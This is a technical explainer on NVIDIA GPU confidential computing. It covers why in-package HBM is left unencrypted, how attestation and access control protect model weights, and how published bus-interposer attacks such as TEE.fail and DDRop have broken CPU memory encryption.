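# Unencrypted GPU memory and the physical trust assumptions of accelerator trusted execution environments

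## What is a GPU trusted execution environment?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that is designed to stop the machine's owner and operating system from reading or changing the code and data inside it. A GPU TEE includes a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning. Its typical user is a company that runs a language model on rented servers. On an ordinary server, the data centre operator could read both the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the customers' prompts.

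Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but data in use stayed exposed because a processor normally needs plaintext to calculate. The industry calls attempts to protect data in use "confidential computing". CPU makers moved first, with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both create a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and shields from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among many tenants. NVIDIA followed in July 2023 with early access to confidential computing on its H100 GPU, part of the Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page now also lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

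Confidential computing (CC) mode is the GPU setting that turns on the protections. The system also needs a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU, which holds the user's data before the GPU gets it and runs the driver that controls the GPU.

### Attackers and trusted parts

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a design should withstand, and those it need not. For GPUs in CC mode, the attacks it should withstand include many on the software side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the system from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic, since NVIDIA has published little of the detail. The paper describes an attacker who controls the host operating system, the hypervisor, the boot firmware and the peripheral devices. A cloud administrator has all of these powers, so the design treats every administrator as a possible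 attacker. The attacker may also record and alter traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a server's CPU and its add-in hardware, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove it from its slot.

A GPU trusted execution environment is not designed to protect against denial of service, since whoever runs the host can always switch the machine off, or against what NVIDIA calls sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of someone who opens the chip package to probe the memory and wiring inside.

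The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Here it includes the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware (all of it written and signed by NVIDIA), and the software inside the CVM. Gu and colleagues stress the CVM because it has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it has in effect broken the GPU's protection too. The GPU's physical package is also part of the TCB, since the design relies on it to hide what is inside.

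Wang and Oswald (2024), in their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, note that a TEE's security depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously. Homomorphic encryption, a purely cryptographic approach that computes on data without decrypting it, would avoid that dependence, but TEEs are faster and easier to use.

A remote user can't inspect the rented machine, so trust has to start with attestation, in which a chip proves its identity, firmware and settings with a signed report. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into every GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. The user's software checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the records match NVIDIA's published reference values.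 A careful model owner hands over the key to the weights only after these checks pass. Attestation therefore moves trust from the cloud operator to NVIDIA, which issues the identities, writes the firmware and supplies the reference values. A valid report also looks much the same whether the GPU is in a guarded hall or on an attacker's workbench, so the user learns little from it about the GPU's physical circumstances.

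Users of a trusted execution environment want confidentiality, integrity and freshness. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered it, and freshness means that data read back is the latest version written. Suppose an attacker copies an encrypted block and puts it back after the victim has updated it. The victim then computes with stale data, even though the attacker has not read or forged anything. Encryption alone does not prevent this. A message authentication code (MAC), which is a short keyed checksum, reveals whether a block has been changed. Including a counter in the MAC calculation also reveals whether the block is an old version.

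### One weight from disk to multiplication

A model weight switches between ciphertext and plaintext several times on its way from a stored file to the circuit that multiplies it, and the mechanism that protects it from outsiders changes each time.

| Stop | Form | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Ciphertext | Encryption; the CVM has the key |
| CPU caches and registers | Plaintext | Access control and the CPU package |
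| CVM memory modules | Ciphertext | Encryption by the CPU, plus access control |
| Staging buffer in shared host memory | Ciphertext | Encryption with a session key |
| PCIe link | Ciphertext | Encryption with the same session key |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Plaintext | Access control and the GPU package |
| GPU caches and registers | Plaintext | Access control and the GPU package |

Encryption protects the weight on disk as long as the key stays secret. Linux systems commonly use LUKS, a standard format for encrypted disks. The disk hardware is not allowed to write into the CVM's private memory, so it delivers the encrypted block containing the weight to memory that the CVM shares with the host. Software in the CVM then copies the block into private memory and decrypts it.

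Any program in the CVM with permission to read the weight can now read it as plaintext, but the weight is encrypted again in the memory modules. This is done by inline memory encryption, in which an engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on every write and decrypts it on every read, using a temporary key unique to this CVM. This is transparent to programs, and someone who taps the memory modules sees only ciphertext.

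The GPU cannot reach the CVM's private memory either, so the weight passes through a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer by NVIDIA), which is host memory that the CVM deliberately shares with the outside. The hypervisor can read the whole buffer, so NVIDIA's software in the CVM first encrypts the weight with a session key that the CVM and the GPU agreed on at start-up, and adds an authentication tag, which is a form of MAC. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, NVIDIA's white paper on the feature, that each end also keeps its own message counter, so a recorded block fails the check if an attacker sends it again. These extra steps slow copying. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured sustained copies into a B300, a Blackwell GPU, at 11.26 GB/s in CC mode and 55.48 GB/s without it. Loading the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-120B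 took 287 seconds with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to use several secure channels at once. (Both authors work for Phala, a confidential-computing vendor, and most of their headline figures come from single runs.) Newer standards should eventually let a GPU read a CVM's memory directly, but according to Gu and colleagues, the notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 still describe staging buffers as the only encrypted route on both Hopper and Blackwell.

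A copy engine, one of the GPU's units for moving data, probably then fetches the block across PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the weight and writes it into the compute protected region (CPR), the part of GPU memory that CC mode closes to the host and to other devices. The NVIDIA software that handles user data is closed, and Gu and colleagues call their account of this step "reasoned speculation". Other measurements fit it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 17,505 calls to the decryption routine in a CVM while 8.25 GiB came back from the GPU. The calls covered 8.44 GiB, in pieces that matched the staging buffer's size. When Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's special instructions for encryption, two-way traffic fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. The CPU is therefore certainly encrypting and decrypting this traffic, but outsiders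 have to infer what the GPU does.

Once the weight is in the CPR, access control rather than encryption protects it. Outside CC mode, a host administrator can read GPU memory through a PCIe address window. In CC mode, a firewall blocks this access. The GPU's own engines are also restricted. A compute engine that has accessed the CPR can no longer access memory outside it, and a copy engine encrypts any data it moves out. When an administrator switches CC mode on or off, the GPU resets and blocks access to its memory until its firmware has wiped it, which is meant to stop an attacker from recovering leftover data after a restart.

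On its short last leg, our weight travels in plaintext from HBM to the GPU die, through the caches and into a register, where the multiplication happens. The GPU has to read the weights from HBM again and again as it generates text, because a large model's weights don't fit in the caches. Wang and Oswald list 80 GB of memory for the H100, but only 256 KB of first-level cache in each of its many processing units and 50 MB of second-level cache.

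NVIDIA's white paper says that Hopper's HBM "is not encrypted", because NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools. Some of the literature disagrees. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, write that CC mode keeps data encrypted "in GPU memory", and Wang and Oswald credit Hopper with "memory encryption". NVIDIA is the better authority on its own chip. The public evidence for Blackwell is thinner. Yin and Wang say that its memory is behind a firewall and not encrypted, but they take this from Gu and colleagues, who experimented on H100s. Their own B300 measurements are consistent with unencrypted memory. In CC mode, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of normal speed and a memory-access test at 91.2%. These results don't rule out encryption, though, because a fast enough encryption engine might slow the GPU just as little.

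When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs in the same server run it together and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Gu and colleagues report that this traffic is plaintext in Hopper's multi-GPU mode because encrypting it would have reduced performance too much. Blackwell can encrypt it. VentureBeat reports that the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 system "encrypts every bus" across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which does not imply that the memory inside those chips is encrypted.

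### The package and the two interposers

The argument for leaving model weights in plaintext depends on where high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and several of these stacks sit right beside the GPU die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The stacks and the die rest on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Each stack has more than a thousand data lines, which are too many and too fine for an ordinary circuit board. The substrate, a small layered board below the interposer, spreads the remaining connections out to the contacts underneath. A metal lid covers the top, or on some models the cooler presses directly on the silicon. A technician handles all of this as one component, and the wires between the HBM and the GPU die never leave it.

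A CPU's main memory is much easier to reach than a GPU's. One of the servers Yin and Wang used had eight GPUs with 288 GB of HBM each, and 32 DDR5 memory modules of 96 GB each in sockets on the motherboard. Anyone who opens the case can pull out a module by hand, and the lines from socket to CPU run across the surface and inner layers of the board. An attacker can also fit a probe board between a module and its socket and record all the signals that pass between them.

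Engineers also call that probe board an interposer. A bus interposer is a tool that an attacker, or an engineer debugging new hardware, inserts between a connector and a component to record or alter traffic. A silicon interposer is a part of the GPU that the manufacturer puts there. When NVIDIA's white paper calls HBM secure against "common physical attack tools, such as interposers", it means bus interposers. The argument is that the HBM wires run through the silicon interposer, so there is no connector where anyone could insert a bus interposer. PCIe and DDR memory do have such connectors, and NVIDIA's stated goal there is that an attacker with a bus interposer should learn nothing, which is why the weight crosses both as ciphertext.

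Some GPUs with a CC mode have memory outside the GPU package. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its confidential-computing software also cover the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has 96 GB of GDDR7 instead of HBM. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around the package, so their data lines run outside it, if only for a few centimetres. Arguments that rely on memory being inside the package therefore do not apply to these lines.

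## Why is the memory inside the GPU package left unencrypted?

A GPU has to hold some data as plaintext. A good cipher turns a number into bits that bear no usable relation to it, so multiplying two encrypted weights gives nonsense unless the encryption is homomorphic, which is slow. The registers that feed the arithmetic units therefore hold plaintext in every ordinary processor, including CPUs. Caches could hold ciphertext, but the chip would then have to decrypt it on every read, and a cache is only useful if it is fast. CPU and GPU makers normally keep plaintext there too.

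Leaving data in HBM unencrypted is a design decision. Every read from HBM passes through a memory controller on the GPU die, and a designer can put an encryption engine there, as AMD and Intel do in their CPUs. NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that one GPU with a CC mode, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts its traffic with "external video memory DRAM". That GPU uses GDDR7, which lies outside the package.

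The rule seems to be that data is plaintext inside the package and encrypted outside it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the protection of CPUs the same way, but a GPU package can hold far more plaintext. NVIDIA's newest server CPU, Vera, has 162 MB of last-level cache, while an H100 package contains 80 GB of DRAM, enough for all the weights of a fairly large model.

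### NVIDIA's reason and the premises behind it

NVIDIA wrote in a 2023 post on the H100 that it does not encrypt the HBM inside the package because this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". The explanation appears in a list of things that CC mode does not slow down, including memory bandwidth and the compute engines, which run "plaintext code on plaintext data". Elsewhere that year, NVIDIA's engineers wrote "common" instead of "everyday" and listed full memory bandwidth as the benefit of leaving the memory unencrypted.

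With the qualifiers "everyday" and "common," NVIDIA claimed only that the usual equipment cannot read HBM, not that nobody can. The post cites no test of even this weaker claim.

The argument for leaving this memory unencrypted is that the added protection isn't worth making the GPU slower. Ordinary tools cannot reach the wires between the HBM and the GPU die, and an attacker who opens the package to get at them will probably break it.

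In its post, NVIDIA states that ordinary tools cannot reach the wires. It only implies that encryption would reduce bandwidth, by mentioning full bandwidth and unencrypted memory together, and doesn't estimate by how much. The argument also depends on a claim the post doesn't make, that opening the package would probably break it. If a thief could open the package and probe a running GPU, the position of the wires would only be an inconvenience.

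The closest thing to this missing premise is a reply about NVLink in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. A user asked whether a physical attacker could read the plaintext that Hopper GPUs exchange over NVLink. The respondent, whose position at NVIDIA (if any) is unclear, agreed that this was possible but explained why it would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it are probably scarce. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to fit one, which might disturb the signals enough to slow the link or corrupt data, and the user might notice. The respondent called the design an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

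Part of this also applies to HBM. Its wires are much finer than the traces on a circuit board, so attaching a probe without disturbing the signals should be even harder. The argument that analysers are scarce applies less well, because HBM follows a published industry standard.

The performance argument for leaving HBM unencrypted could also weaken over time. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the updated version of NVIDIA's white paper, describes encrypted NVLink on Blackwell. Rubin also encrypts NVLink, at twice Blackwell's speed. HBM is harder to encrypt, since NVIDIA lists Rubin's bandwidth as up to 22 TB/s for HBM4 and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Still, the NVLink example shows that NVIDIA can accept a performance overhead it avoided one generation earlier.

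Plaintext HBM is also easier to justify when tenants don't share a GPU, though NVIDIA's documents don't mention this. A server CPU runs many tenants' virtual machines in the same memory modules, and a separate key for each CVM helps keep them apart. In the GPU modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine at a time, so the HBM holds no other tenant's data for a separate key to protect. The GPU wipes its memory between tenants to protect each tenant's data from the next. Encrypting the HBM would therefore mainly help against attacks on the hardware itself.

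### From film playback to CC mode

CC mode grew out of NVIDIA's video protected region, a copy-protection feature. When a GPU plays a protected film, it decrypts and decodes the video and stores the finished frames in this region of GPU memory, because the computer's owner might try to copy them. Any engine that reads from the region triggers a fault if it then tries to write outside it. The one exception is a secured display engine, which can send the frames to a screen. Because the hardware controls where the frames can go, the region does not have to be encrypted to protect them.

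When confidential computing appeared, a few people at NVIDIA wondered whether the same approach could protect computation. They found that Ampere, the generation before Hopper, already had the building blocks for a partial version. New firmware could set aside an enclave in GPU memory. Only a secure microcontroller called SEC2 could both read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted the data it copied out. Every other engine would fault if it tried to write outside the enclave.

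NVIDIA called this Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing. NVIDIA built a proof of concept, which Microsoft offered to Azure users in a private preview. The feature could keep data confidential but not code, and it could not guarantee the integrity of either. For example, an administrator could not have read a model owner's weights, but the owner could not have been sure that the GPU was running the right program on the right data.

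Full protection needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the development of the H100 and NVIDIA's teams managed to fit in. The late request may be another reason HBM was left unencrypted, though NVIDIA does not give this reason. Adding an encryption engine to every memory channel would have been a big change to the busiest data path on the chip, whereas the firewalls and fault rules extended something that already existed. This is a guess, and it would explain only Hopper, because NVIDIA had years of notice for later generations.

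### Access control in place of encryption

The H100 divides its memory into the compute protected region (CPR) and an unprotected region that outsiders can access freely. The PCIe firewall blocks the CPU from accessing the CPR and most of the GPU's control registers, and a second firewall stops other GPUs from reaching the CPR over NVLink. The GPU's own engines are restricted by an adapted form of the old video rule. Among the engines that user programs can operate, only the copy engines may write outside the CPR, and they encrypt their output using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key.

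Against several attackers, access control protects the model weight we followed in the previous section just as well as encrypted memory would. The PCIe firewall blocks a hypervisor that requests the weight's address over PCIe, and the NVLink firewall blocks a neighbouring GPU. If a malicious program on the GPU itself tries to copy the weight into unprotected memory, a compute engine faults and a copy engine delivers ciphertext. The firewalls also keep the hypervisor and the neighbouring GPU from getting ciphertext that they could save and put back later.

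However, these rules only apply to requests that pass through the GPU's own circuits. Someone with a probe on the HBM wires can read the weight in plaintext without making a request that the GPU could block.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list access checks, control of memory pages, address translation and memory encryption as techniques that CPUs can combine to protect a CVM. Access checks mainly stop software from using the CPU to read memory that belongs to someone else, while encryption protects against an attacker who bypasses the CPU and accesses the memory modules directly. Because the H100 leaves the memory inside its package unencrypted, it relies on the package alone to stop that attacker.

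### Graviton and Graphcore's IPU

Researchers trusted the GPU package years before the H100. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno proposed a GPU TEE called Graviton in 2018 and wanted to show that manufacturers could add it to existing designs cheaply. They changed the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the driver, and left the processing cores and the memory controller unchanged.

Graviton had to treat GPU memory as trustworthy because a memory controller without an encryption engine writes plaintext. It assumed that an attacker could not read or alter anything inside the GPU package, including stacked memory connected through a silicon interposer. The attacker could tamper with host memory and PCIe traffic outside the package, so Graviton encrypted data moving between the CPU and the GPU. On emulated hardware, Graviton had overheads of 17% to 33%, mostly from that encryption.

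Like Graviton, the H100 leaves data unencrypted inside the GPU package and encrypts it outside. NVIDIA's engineers trace their design to the video protected region, so the similarity doesn't mean that they took the idea from Graviton. Both groups had a similar reason to choose this boundary, because trusting the package lets designers leave the path between the processor and its memory unchanged.

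Volos and Vaswani later worked with colleagues on a TEE that relies on a narrower physical assumption, for Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI chip. The GC200 version of the IPU has about 900 MB of fast memory on the same piece of silicon as its processing cores, and the experimental security extensions keep code and data encrypted whenever they are outside the chip. An attacker who opened the package would find no plaintext on wires between dies and would have to probe the circuits of the processor die.

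The drawback of the IPU's design is its limited memory capacity. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model take up 60 GB. The weights alone would fill about 67 IPUs, but they fit in a single H100. GPU makers put so much DRAM in the package because of large language models, and that DRAM also broadens the physical trust assumption.

### What NVIDIA has published about Blackwell and Rubin

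NVIDIA states plainly that the HBM in its Hopper GPUs is not encrypted. Its published documents are less direct about its later data-centre GPUs and the LPDDR5X memory used by its own CPUs.

| Processor | Memory | Location | NVIDIA's published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM3 | In the GPU package | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | HBM3e | In the GPU package | No clear statement |
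| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7 | On the circuit board | Encrypted |
| Rubin GPU | HBM4 | In the GPU package | No clear statement |
| Grace CPU | LPDDR5X | Outside the GPU package | No confidential computing |
| Vera CPU | LPDDR5X | On separate modules | Confidential computing supported; memory encryption not specified |

The B200, a Blackwell GPU, very probably leaves its HBM unencrypted, which agrees with what Yin and Wang wrote about Blackwell. The best evidence is in NVIDIA's release notes, which describe CC mode on the B200 and on the RTX PRO 6000 in two almost identical paragraphs. The main difference in substance is that only the RTX PRO 6000 paragraph mentions encrypted traffic to external memory. It would be strange for NVIDIA to leave this out if the B200 also encrypted its HBM.

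The updated white paper doesn't contradict this, though one phrase is loosely worded. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". They more likely mean keys for data that moves between the CVM and the GPU than keys the GPU uses to encrypt its own memory, because their paper covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, and Hopper does not encrypt its HBM.

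NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that CC mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% when a B300 system ran a 397-billion-parameter model. It attributes the slowdown on Blackwell to extra delay in submitting work to the GPU and slower transfers from the CPU. The omission of memory encryption from this list does not show whether HBM is encrypted, because the post counts the RTX PRO 6000, which does encrypt its memory, among the Blackwell GPUs with CC.

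NVIDIA writes that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack enables a "fully encrypted" trusted execution environment, and lists the technologies that make this possible. One is a protocol that establishes trust between a CVM and a device. The others encrypt PCIe, NVLink between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C, the direct connection between Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. The list does not include HBM4, so VentureBeat's "every bus" probably excludes the wires between the HBM4 and the GPU die.

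Two other NVIDIA pages use wording broad enough to include memory. In its post on the Rubin GPU's architecture, NVIDIA says the design is meant to secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use". On its product page, it says the rack protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Registers have to hold plaintext while the GPU calculates, so "protects" must mean something other than encryption for registers, and it may for memory too. NVIDIA doesn't say in any of these documents whether Rubin encrypts HBM4. It is safer to assume that it doesn't, because NVIDIA has prominently announced encryption when adding it elsewhere.

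The LPDDR5X beside NVIDIA's CPUs is a separate case because it lies outside the GPU package. NVIDIA marks confidential computing as not available on Grace, its older, Arm-based CPU, so a user who needs a CVM today has to use a different CPU. Nertney's original 2023 white paper listed Arm processors with Arm's own confidential-computing architecture among the possible hosts for an H100, but the 2025 update lists only Intel and AMD.

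Vera supports confidential computing, which an NVIDIA representative named Harris credited with making a rack-scale TEE possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Vera can have up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X on compact modules, which NVIDIA chose partly because they are easier to service. Because a technician can replace these modules, they are much more exposed than HBM, and the case for leaving HBM in plaintext doesn't apply to them. AMD and Intel encrypt the equivalent memory for their CVMs, so one would expect Vera to do the same. NVIDIA's post confirms that the link between Vera and the GPU is encrypted but doesn't mention encryption for the modules.

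NVIDIA's post does not specify the encryption of the LPDDR5X modules, which could affect users directly. Vera and Rubin let programs treat LPDDR5X and HBM4 as one pool of memory, and NVIDIA suggests using the pool to offload the KV cache, the intermediate results that a language model keeps for the text it is working on. These results come from users' prompts, and when the GPU's HBM4 fills up, they can move across an encrypted link to the LPDDR5X modules.

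## What has CPU memory encryption protected, and where has it failed?

CPU makers encrypt main memory because it sits in sockets that anyone with physical access to the server can reach. DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after it loses power, so without encryption a thief could unplug a module and read it in another machine. Encryption stops this attack because the thief gets only one snapshot of ciphertext and no key. Encryption has worked much worse against bus interposers, which let an attacker watch the same address for hours and see how its ciphertext changes.

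### How AES-XTS encrypts a block

Server CPUs from AMD and Intel encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative of it. AES is a cipher that turns a 16-byte block of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext under a secret key. The CPU moves memory in lines of 64 bytes, so each line contains four blocks. In textbook AES-XTS, the encryption engine has two secret keys, K1 and K2, and takes four steps for each block:

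1. It encrypts the address with K2, which gives a 16-byte mask, T. (For the other blocks in the line, it derives further masks from the first by a fixed multiplication.)
2. It combines the plaintext P with T by XOR, written ⊕, which flips each bit of P where T has a 1.
3. It encrypts the result with K1.
4. It applies T by XOR again, which gives the ciphertext C.

The engine encrypts a plaintext block P as C = E(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E(K2, address). To read the block back, it recomputes T from the address and reverses the steps.

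Because the encryption depends on the physical address, the same weight stored at two addresses produces different ciphertexts. An attacker also gains little by copying ciphertext to another address, since it decrypts to nonsense there. But identical data at the same physical address produces identical ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

Suppose a program stores either YES or NO in a block whose other contents never change. The table shows four writes to that block, with made-up ciphertexts shortened to four digits. The last column shows counter mode, an alternative that Intel used earlier.

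| Write | Value | AES-XTS ciphertext | Counter-mode ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NO | 8A41 | 51D7 |
| 2 | YES | 3F0C | E290 |
| 3 | NO | 8A41 | 0B6E |
| 4 | NO | 8A41 | 97F3 |

With AES-XTS, an eavesdropper without the key can still see that the first, third and fourth values are the same. If they also know that the program always starts with NO, they can work out which ciphertext corresponds to which value and read every later value without breaking AES.

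### What Intel gave up when SGX grew

Intel's earlier design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) as first released for ordinary PCs, didn't have this weakness. SGX protects an enclave, a region of memory that belongs to one program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

The original SGX gave each 64-byte line a counter that went up on every write. In counter mode, the engine encrypts the address and counter, then XORs the result with the plaintext, so C = P ⊕ E(K, address, counter). A new counter value gives a new ciphertext even if the data hasn't changed.

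SGX also stored a MAC for each line to detect tampering. But the counters are too numerous to fit on the CPU, so SGX has to keep them in main memory too. With MACs alone, an attacker could save a line with its MAC and counter and restore all three later, and they would still match.

SGX used a tree of counters, often called a hash tree or integrity tree, to provide freshness, which means that an attacker can't pass off an old line of memory as current. A second layer of counters protected the counters of the individual lines, a third layer protected the second, and so on up to a few counters that never left the CPU. To replay an old line, an attacker would have had to roll back every counter above it, including those inside the chip.

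The tree used too much memory bandwidth once cloud customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves, because the CPU may have to fetch a counter from every level before it can verify a line of memory. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021, explains that each extra level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory. The TEE.fail paper, whose attack is described below, reports that the move to servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. That is a factor of 2,048, so the old design would have needed about four more levels.

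Intel removed the integrity tree, along with the counters and MACs, and kept only AES-XTS encryption, which adds little delay to each memory access. To stop software from tampering with enclaves, Intel used a spare bit in the error-correction data to mark memory lines that belong to an enclave, and had trusted firmware check the memory layout at start-up.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the server version of SGX protects less than the original against an attacker with hardware access. In their comparison, the original offers confidentiality, integrity and freshness against such an attacker. The server version offers neither integrity nor freshness, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, "not while the system is changing the data". A bus interposer lets an attacker watch the ciphertext as the data changes.

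Neither AMD's SEV-SNP nor Intel's TDX can detect that a line of memory is out of date. SEV-SNP adds a table in main memory that records who owns each 4 KB page, and the CPU checks it before allowing an access. This blocks unauthorized requests that a hypervisor makes through the CPU. TDX has an optional mode that adds a message authentication code (MAC) to each line, which lets the CPU detect that somebody has altered the line.

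*SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to restore freshness with less overhead. The CPU and the memory module would each count the messages between them and use the count to disguise every MAC on the bus, so a recorded message would fail the check if replayed later. In the paper's evaluation, this came within 1% of the speed of encryption alone and was 18.8% faster on average than a modern integrity tree. But it needs new logic inside the DRAM chips, so a CPU maker can't introduce it alone. It would also leave AES-XTS unchanged, so someone who only listens to the bus could still build a dictionary.

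### Four bus interposers

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, academic teams published four attacks on these designs using bus interposers that they had built themselves.

| Attack | Memory | Protection attacked | What the bus interposer does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects addresses | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Records traffic | About $1,000 |
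| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Discards writes | $159 in parts |

DDR4 is the older generation of memory modules, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

Battering RAM grew out of *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an even cheaper attack that requires about $10 and one-time access to a memory module. BadRAM creates aliases, pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that the CPU doesn't guard. It broke SEV-SNP's attestation, and the CPU makers responded by checking for aliases at start-up. Battering RAM, from an overlapping team, gets past this check because its bus interposer is transparent during start-up. According to the researchers' website, flipping a switch later makes the interposer redirect protected addresses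 to locations that the attacker controls (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, Battering RAM let researchers read and write any enclave's memory in plaintext on SGX and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. The result on SGX was probably worse because SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key, so the encryption engine will decrypt one enclave's ciphertext for another. SEV-SNP uses a separate key for each CVM.

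WireTap uses a bus interposer that only reads memory traffic. With it, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue built a dictionary like the one in the YES/NO example and extracted a key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers said that an attacker with this key can pass as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection. They then used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain whose members rely on SGX to keep data private, and received the secret seed that its members share.

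WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, so a cloud operator could still have hoped that newer memory was too fast for cheap equipment. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues put the cost of listening to a memory bus at about $170,000. They worked out which parts of memory the victim was using from the addresses, which travel unencrypted, and did not try to decode the data. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues listened to a DDR5 bus for less than $1,000. They built the bus interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons and recorded its signals with outdated, second-hand logic analysers.

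TEE.fail used cheap, old equipment that could not keep up with DDR5 at full speed, so the researchers had to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice. They could also monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight modules with two channels each before TDX or SGX will run. They therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored channel. A dishonest operator would have both the software control and the hardware access this requires.

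The most valuable key that Chuang and colleagues extracted was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestation reports. To sign something, a program first picks a secret random number, and anyone who learns this number can calculate the signing key from the signature. The program splits the number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a small table. The table has so few entries that the researchers could record the ciphertext of each one and then recognise which entries the program picked. They needed only one signature to recover the key, and the machine had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status at the time.

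AMD's newest server CPUs have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's ciphertext. It doesn't stop someone from reading the ciphertext from the wires, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a program in a CVM on these CPUs too. The program, part of the OpenSSL encryption library, used constant-time code, which is designed so that timing reveals nothing about a key.

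*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) removed the need to slow the bus by using a board of fast switches that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. Battering RAM's address manipulation isn't practical on DDR5 because the command format has changed. DDRop instead exploits the bus's error handling to make the memory module discard a write without the CPU detecting the loss. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues had described this kind of attack four years earlier, but DDRop is the first active attack to work on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

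On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop attack drops writes to take over page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. When trusted firmware creates a new table, it fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then access any physical address.

They used this access in two attacks. First, they switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plaintext. They couldn't choose the value they wrote, because the victim's settings are encrypted with a different key and any change decrypts to random bits, but each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the bit that enables debug mode. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed nothing wrong. Second, they started a rogue virtual machine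 and replaced the record of what it had loaded, so it passed attestation as a trusted one.

TDX's optional mode with MACs would have prevented the attack on the victim's debug setting, but not the forged attestation, because the attacker forges it by changing data encrypted with their own machine's key. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

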